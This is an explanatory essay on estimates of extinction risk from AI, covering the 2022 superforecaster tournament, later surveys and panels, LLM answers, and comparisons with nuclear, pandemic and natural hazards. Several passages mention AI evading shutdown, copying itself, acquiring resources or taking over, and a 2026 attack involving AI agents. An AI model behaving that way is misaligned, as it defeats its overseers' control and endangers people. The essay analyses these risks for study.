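The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. One of the institute's leaders is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers.

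Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that each group had to face the other's arguments. In the last stage, every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation in total.

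It is hard to pay people for accuracy on a question that resolves in 2100, and nobody could collect for correctly predicting extinction. For the near-term questions, the institute set aside money to pay out in 2024. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict one another's forecasts and the closest predictions score best. This relies on the assumption that participants have no better way to predict those forecasts than to work out the right answer themselves. The institute also offered prizes for good explanations.

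The tournament counted it as extinction if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. It also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
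| Extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The tournament's figures of 1% and 6% are medians for extinction from any cause, with the experts from all fields combined. People sometimes quote them as the figures for AI, and Karger himself did so at one point in the interview.

Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that superforecasters expect roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, and AI experts roughly 25%. The two groups therefore disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether one would kill nearly everyone. Both shares look high given RAND's finding that the last survivors would be very hard to kill, unless most of the catastrophes these people had in mind involve an AI with the goal of killing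 everyone.

Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. On one question, the gap between the groups fell from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but the experts' figure was still about ten times the forecasters'. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

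The format may also be to blame. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey did not notice anyone on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Other participants recalled waiting a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username. These are good reasons to doubt that the groups heard each other's best arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

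### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included eleven skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and eleven worried participants, all domain experts. The worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a leading danger.

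Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the other side's arguments had not caused even these small changes. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap can't show how common either view is, and the project is more useful for the reasons it uncovered for the disagreement.

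Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. But a reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. That point concerns whether safety or disaster is the default, and Carlsmith's list and the case for near-certain doom also differ on this question.

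The two groups also disagreed little about the next few years. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and it was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. The skeptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in 2026 did not establish all three abilities, but a skeptic who accepts its account should now think the finding much more likely than 1%.

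The two groups differed most over timing. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%. At a constant yearly rate, 30% over a thousand years is about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or to be less severe than an existential catastrophe.

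The groups' dates depended on their choice of reference class. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. Another reader of the results thought this counted heavily against the worried group, because a long argument that fails to persuade people with good predictive records is probably a bad one. The strength of this objection depends on how good those people's records are on AI.

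### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute announced when it published its check of them. Participants had badly underestimated AI. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

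| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is evidence that they better understood how fast AI was advancing. This evidence is weaker than four separate successes would be, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters where technology advanced more slowly than expected. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide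 from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would explain both the experts' better forecasts about AI and their worse forecast about carbon capture.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. This is a good reason to give a group's median more weight than any one person's figure, including Hubinger's 10%.

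The most important result for the question of extinction is that participants who did well on the near-term questions were no more and no less worried about the long-term risks than those who did badly. Readers therefore can't yet settle the question by trusting whoever has the better record.

More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the experts will have a much better record on timing, but nobody will yet have a record of judging what such a machine would do.

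### Surveys since the tournament

In late 2023 a large survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no end date. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They answered before most of the progress described above, so these figures are historical.

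In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security surveyed the leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and disempowerment may account for much of the total. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. A news report that used the median as the chance that AI kills everyone would therefore be wrong.

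The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that an AI exists that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The safety leaders' median date for their own version of AGI was 2033.

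Panelists had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer, but they may still have been too cautious. They predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, up from one and a half hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts it at 10%, with AI accounting for about two-thirds of the total risk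 of a catastrophe that size. The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on the larger scale at 12%, without any assumption about the pace of progress. Experts' estimates have not obviously risen since then, despite four years of surprising advances. The comparison is loose, because the panel has different members, and they answered before the Hugging Face attack in July.

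In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reported how 241 AI models answered the question from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with zero to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, but newer ones did not, and longer reasoning barely changed the estimate.

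Agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from overlapping text that includes published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Combining the models' answers with people's would partly count the same human opinions twice. Kauk also thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | By | Median |
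|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| 11 chosen skeptics | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 chosen worried experts | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
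| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 241 AI models | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 10% |

Only the first two rows are about extinction alone, and those answers are four years old.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

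People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it, and this alone can produce a high median risk estimate among AI safety researchers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and half of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people who say 1% and 50 who say 30%. A survey of the field will find a median of 30%, though the median for all 1,000 researchers is 1%. The agreement among the 50 therefore adds little evidence beyond the arguments themselves. They could still be right, since they may have changed careers because they looked into the question and found the arguments good.

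The tournament had a milder form of the problem. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Experts who found the subject silly may never have signed up.

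Wording can matter even more. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. It then asked the same people to answer in odds, after showing them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

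The second answer may not be the true one. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, apparently to mean "extremely unlikely" rather than any particular figure. Examples can also push an estimate up. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

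At the time of that interview, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to small probabilities than the public, and many experts already had settled views, so the effect on them is probably much smaller. But if it reduced their answers by a factor even one hundredth as large as it did for the public, the experts' 3% would become 0.0005%.

A median also doesn't show how much people within a group disagree. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Among superforecasters who gave a figure above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The researchers' mean in 2023 was three times their median because a minority gave very high figures. As with rival reference classes, the mean suits someone who thinks one of the researchers is right but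 has no idea which. The median is safer if the highest answers come from people who handle percentages badly, as the wording experiment suggests at least some do.

### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all these figures as a basis for government decisions. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine it with observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to calculate how often large ones should occur, but no comparable theory exists for AI companies and governments. The third is personal judgment, which skeptics have no reason to trust unless the forecaster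 has a record of being right.

They add that no record could be good enough to show that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell which is better by one standard scoring rule, because the two differ only on rare events and then only slightly. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously and still have an excellent score.

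After Hubinger's warning, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) made the same case to a wider audience in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She also thinks that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. Tournament participants' explanations are mostly informal speculation, such as that AI might cool the planet to help its computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Neither choosing a reference class nor using a list like Carlsmith's provides a method, since both depend on judgment at the points that matter most.

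Their argument about track records is weaker. Checking a track record takes 100 million forecasts only if the rare events are mixed in with everything else. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million each. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of them happened, so seeing none happen would be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Karger's colleagues are running experiments of roughly this kind, using rare events with known frequencies. These can show who inflates small probabilities in general, but not whether the probability of extinction by AI is small, so the objection stands on that point.

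One reply is that people act on how likely they think something is, whether or not they write down a number. Karger points out that politicians who hold hearings on extinction already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and that a debate goes better when people state the beliefs they start with. Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number usually imply one. Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer. Lina Khan showed how vague such words can be when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission. She called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of doom at about 15%, five times the AI experts' median for extinction.

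The charge of hiding a number also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which compares two probabilities, the risk with restrictions and the risk without them. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. The essay has no good answer to either question. A person can avoid hiding a number by giving a range, such as 0.01% to 10%, and admitting that some decisions would be right at one end and wrong at the other.

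Credences guide action, but that is no reason to adopt someone else's. Hickman offers the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, the forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on February 24. Those forecasters could watch troop movements and find out within weeks whether they were right. People who forecast extinction by 2100 can do neither, so the example gives good reason to track AI's progress in numbers but little reason to trust a figure for extinction.

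Sometimes the disputed estimate doesn't change the decision. When the tournament's organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, though their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when the decision does depend on the number. If a government would ban a technology at a 10% risk but not at 0.1%, it is reasonable to demand more evidence than a survey.

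### How far to defer

Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% before he read the tournament's results in 2023. He found no good excuse for ignoring them, since the participants seemed competent and the incentives reasonable, but he was unimpressed by some of the skeptics' arguments. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. That is about what he would have got by giving a third of the weight to the AI experts' 3% and two-thirds to his own view:

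0.35 × 3% + 0.65 × 33% = 22.5%

A skeptic who started at 0.01% and used the same weights would arrive at 1.1%. Giving the experts this much weight cuts the worried person's estimate by a third but multiplies the skeptic's by more than a hundred. Skeptics who urge others to respect the experts should be prepared to raise their own estimates by that factor, or else explain why the experts deserve less than a third of the weight.

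The 2022 figures also need adjusting for what has happened since. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These conditional answers are a better starting point today than the headline medians, because the participants' main mistake was about the speed of AI. The estimate should be somewhat higher still, because these answers don't allow for AGI arriving decades before 2070, which would leave less time to make it safe, or for what was learned from the Hugging Face attack about how AI agents behave. People may also overstate small probabilities when they answer in percentages, which would be a reason to go lower, but nobody has yet measured the size of this effect among comparable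 experts and forecasters.

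## Putting AI on one scale with nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade is equivalent to about 1% a year. If that yearly risk never changes, the chance of extinction by 2100, which is 7.4 decades away, is 54% (1 − 0.9⁷·⁴). That is 18 times the 3% that the 2022 tournament's AI experts gave for the same outcome, although the unadjusted figures differ only by a factor of about three.

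### Making two estimates comparable

Estimates of different risks are comparable only if they cover the same outcome and period and assume the same conditions.

The outcome is the hardest part to define, because researchers set very different thresholds for a "global catastrophe". In *Extinction of the human species*, a review from the University of Cambridge, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) mentions two: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and the death of 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. Covid-19 meets the first threshold, but even the 1918 influenza falls short of the second. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as catastrophic. Definitions of "existential risk" also vary. According to AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, the US law that commissioned a government study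 of these dangers uses the term only for human extinction.

Differences in conditions are easier to adjust for. The 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures cannot be compared with an unconditional estimate for nuclear war until they are weighted by the chance of each rate of progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would get 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%).

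Converting a risk from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. A constant yearly risk suits asteroids, because human activity doesn't affect how often large ones cross the Earth's path. It suits nuclear war less well, since 1962 was far more dangerous than most years, and it may not suit AI at all. No AI could have killed everyone in 2000. The danger may peak when AI first becomes able to overpower people, and then fall if people have learned to control it.

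In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. Suppose someone thinks such AI has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance by 2100, and that its arrival would carry a one-time 10% risk of extinction. Their estimate of extinction risk is then 4% for the decade and 9% by 2100. Extrapolating the 4% at a constant rate would give 26% by 2100, almost three times too much. Unless Hubinger clarifies the 10% estimate, it could similarly mean anything from slightly over 10% by 2100 to well over 54%.

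### Ord's estimates of 2020

The best-known attempt to put all these dangers on one scale is Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a century:

- AI with aims that conflict with ours: 1 in 10
- Engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- Nuclear war: 1 in 1,000
- Climate change: 1 in 1,000
- Natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000
- Supervolcanoes: 1 in 10,000
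- Asteroids and comets: 1 in 1,000,000

Ord's total for all causes, including dangers nobody has thought of yet, was 1 in 6. He meant his figures to show only the order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people will anchor on them anyway. Critics have argued that the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

Four years later, in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the numbers had moved far. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

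The case for lower climate risk is partly that countries' emissions were no longer heading toward the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5 to 4.5°C, where it had stood for four decades, to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord points out that people reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the narrower range only showed that the danger had always been smaller than it seemed. One reader of *The Precipice Revisited* replied that climate scientists now expect severe harm at lower temperatures than before, which could cancel out some or all of the improvement.

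Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was nearing its end, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. Ord had kept the original estimate low because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to cause extinction. That reason weakens if the arsenals grow.

Covid-19 exposed weak institutions, but it also led to several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. For AI, Ord thought that competition between companies had increased the danger and that governments' new interest had reduced it. The shift to language models had mixed effects. These models are trained on a great deal of text about human values, so the challenge had become making them care about those values. Ord was also relieved that language models are not inherently agents,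 but this is out of date because his talk predates the AI agents of 2026.

### Seven dangers in one table

The table below combines several sources to give the chance that each danger causes a catastrophe or extinction by 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. The figures for asteroids and eruptions come from ÓhÉigeartaigh. Most of the catastrophe figures come from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023), which summarizes about 5,000 predictions by a crowd of forecasters. The extinction figures for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI are medians from the 2022 tournament, with the superforecasters' median listed first and the experts' second.

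| Danger | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.0006% (impact of a rock over 1 km wide) | Lower still | Counts of tracked asteroids, models of impacts |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.001% to 0.12% (eruption as large as Toba) | Under 0.01% | Counts of past eruptions |
| Natural pandemics | Under 1% | Under 0.01% | Counts of smaller pandemics, humanity's survival |
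| Engineered pandemics | 1.5% | 0.01% to 1% | Judgment, some laboratory results |
| Nuclear war | 2.9% | 0.07% to 0.55% | Climate models, judgment |
| Climate change | 0.00% | No tournament figure; very low in Ord's view | Climate models, judgment |
| AI | 6.2% (crowd, 2023); 2% or 10% (panel, 2026) | 0.38% to 3% | Judgment |

The 0.01% ceiling for natural dangers follows from the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived. This ceiling may be too low, since modern societies depend on long supply chains that earlier humans did not have.

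Even estimates of the best-measured risks depend partly on judgment. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and they put the chance that one hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. But this is the chance of an impact, and scientists disagree about how many people would die. Some think groups of people would survive even a ten-kilometer asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago. Estimates of how often a supervolcanic eruption the size of Toba occurs range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million, and volcanologists doubt that one eruption could kill everyone.

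Physical models of nuclear war assume that the war has already begun, so they don't estimate how likely it is. One team calculates that after a war between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and more than five billion people could die. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

The record for engineered pandemics consists almost entirely of small attacks. Terrorists used biological agents in 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019 and killed nine people. This is weak evidence of safety, because these groups may have lacked the ability rather than the will. Researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA in about six months for roughly $100,000. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the tournament's organizers moved the question about engineered pathogens from the main event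 to a separate survey because they worried about giving people ideas.

The crowd's forecasts also show why AI leads by so much on extinction. The crowd considered an AI catastrophe about twice as likely as a nuclear one, but near extinction more than 50 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. Near extinction here means that at least 95% of people die within 25 years, which could still leave about 400 million alive. These forecasts imply that over half of AI catastrophes would go that far, compared with about one in 48 nuclear catastrophes. AI's lead therefore rests mostly on the belief that a hostile AI would keep killing people after the initial disaster, which a nuclear winter could not do.

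AI's lead over the other risks is much less certain for catastrophes that leave survivors. If AI progresses slowly, the 2026 panel's estimate of 2% would put it below nuclear war, which the crowd estimated at 2.9%.

### Why climate change drops out

Climate change gets a zero, despite the harm scientists expect from it, largely because a catastrophe has to kill 10% of humanity within five years to count. Suppose climate change killed ten million people every year for 80 years. It would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive today, and be one of the worst disasters in history. But no five-year period would include more than 50 million of these deaths, about 0.6% of humanity, so the forecasters would be right to answer zero.

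Deaths that climate change helps cause can also be counted under other risks. If drought contributes to a war between two nuclear powers, most people will attribute the deaths to nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites researchers who consider the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored" partly for this reason. One model predicts that at very high levels of carbon dioxide, a common type of low cloud would break up and add another 8°C of warming, though the researchers who built it stress how uncertain this is. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill still conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. That conclusion seems to fit the evidence best, but it doesn't justify ranking climate change last among global problems.

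Critch and Tsimerman's scenario in which most people starve could drop out in the same way if the deaths took several decades.

### When AI causes a pandemic or a war

The table's rows also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the deaths could count under AI or under engineered pandemics. Chin treats AI-assisted biological weapons as an AI risk. Ord discusses them under pandemics and reserves the AI estimate for systems whose aims conflict with ours. Both choices are reasonable, but adding an AI estimate defined Chin's way to a pandemic estimate defined Ord's way would count the same deaths twice.

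An invented example shows the effect on the ranking. Over a century, there is a 1% chance that people kill everyone with a virus they made without AI, a 2% chance that they do it with a virus AI helped them make, and a 2% chance that AI kills everyone on its own.

| | Grouped by weapon | Grouped by AI's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 3% | 1% |
| AI | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 5% | 5% |

The total is the same in both columns, but the order reverses. Someone who took the 3% for pandemics from one column and the 4% for AI from the other would get 7%. To avoid counting the overlapping cases twice, researchers have to decide where those cases belong before they estimate anything, as Critch and Tsimerman did for their five classes.

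The overlap between AI risk and pandemic risk could be large. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI's capabilities raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. If that is right, AI accounts for four-fifths of that risk, and an older estimate for engineered pandemics may be too low unless the forecasters expected AI to advance this far.

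AI could also lower the risk from other dangers. The study behind PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* ranks AI as the most dangerous of four threats but says it may help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. An estimate of the risk from AI that includes the harm it causes through other dangers should also subtract the harm it prevents.

Dangers other than AI can also make each other worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it can't organize a mission to deflect an asteroid. Several past mass extinctions probably had more than one cause. A table with one row for each danger leaves out such combinations, so it can miss some risks and count others twice.

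### How governments rank these dangers

The UK government's National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026, scores 87 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a new pandemic the highest impact score and a 5% to 25% chance within five years, or 1% to 5.6% a year. The low end of that yearly range is almost the same as Hubinger's yearly rate for the death of everyone, but the register's pandemic is one in which up to half the population falls ill.

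BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that failure of the drinking water supply ranks alongside a pandemic at the top of the register. This order suits a government deciding how many water tankers and hospital beds it needs, but it would make no sense as a ranking of threats to humanity. The register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so extinction from any cause could not appear in it.

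The scale is also too coarse for such risks, because its lowest band covers everything below 0.2%. Converted to five years at a constant rate, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI is about 0.02%, which would fall in the lowest band. Ord's 1 in 10 for a century becomes 0.5% and would fall in the second band. Hubinger's 10% in a decade becomes 5.1% and would fall in the fourth, the same band as a pandemic.

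The UK government does not place AI on this scale. When asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026 that the government treats AI as a chronic risk. It puts climate change in the same category. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives no probabilities for the 26 chronic risks, on the ground that the usual methods work less well for widespread, lasting problems. That description fits job losses or disinformation, but it fits a sudden loss of control badly, since that would be the kind of emergency the main register exists for. AI's absence from the register therefore does not show how likely the government thinks such a loss is.

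The US Congress asked for a study of six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) used different specialists for each danger and estimates likelihoods only "where feasible". RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, while the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes stayed constant. These conclusions don't rank the six dangers, but they can all be defended without inventing a likelihood for AI.

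In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, called AI and engineered pandemics the two greatest catastrophic risks. He attributed about three-quarters of the total risk to them, using Ord's estimates rounded to 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, out of a total of 17%. With Ord's original fractions, the share is 80%.

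The lecture shows how people can change the outcome an estimate refers to when they repeat it. Leigh defined extinction as the loss of the whole species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act", and then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of it. Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that leave survivors with no hope of recovery, so the odds of extinction alone should be lower. A minister's lecture isn't an official assessment, and this one adds no independent evidence to Ord's judgment.

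### Comparing a measurement with a judgment

Ord's list puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in 1,000,000, based largely on counting, but the estimates directly above it rest mostly on one person's judgment. Leigh describes the difference using the economics term "Knightian uncertainty", which means that nobody can calculate the odds as an insurer would.

One objection to listing the asteroid and AI figures in the same column is that it makes them look equally reliable. Another year of AI research could raise or lower the AI figure several-fold, while another year of astronomy will hardly change the asteroid figure. But leaving AI out would be worse, because many readers would take a blank as a zero. The asteroid figure also depends partly on judgment. If the chance of a large impact is 1 in 120,000 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one is 1 in 1,000,000, Ord must have judged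 that only about one such impact in eight would cause an existential catastrophe.

Two risk estimates can be compared on one scale if readers check whether the gap between them is larger than the likely error. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids. If he exaggerated the AI risk a thousandfold, it would still be 100 times the asteroid risk. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ only by a factor of three, and nobody can judge either risk that precisely.

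Even the ranking of AI above asteroids is not completely certain. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages cut its median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 were too high by the same factor, the corrected figure would be 1 in 6 million, below the figure for asteroids. The ranking therefore depends on experts being less sensitive to wording than the public, which is very likely.

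A stricter method is to give each danger a range and rank one above another only if the ranges don't overlap. These are the estimates for the three largest dangers:

| Danger | Superforecasters (extinction by 2100) | Experts (extinction by 2100) | Ord (existential catastrophe in a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

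By this rule, all three rank above asteroids, but none ranks above another. For example, the lowest estimate for AI, 0.38%, is below the highest for nuclear war, 0.55%.

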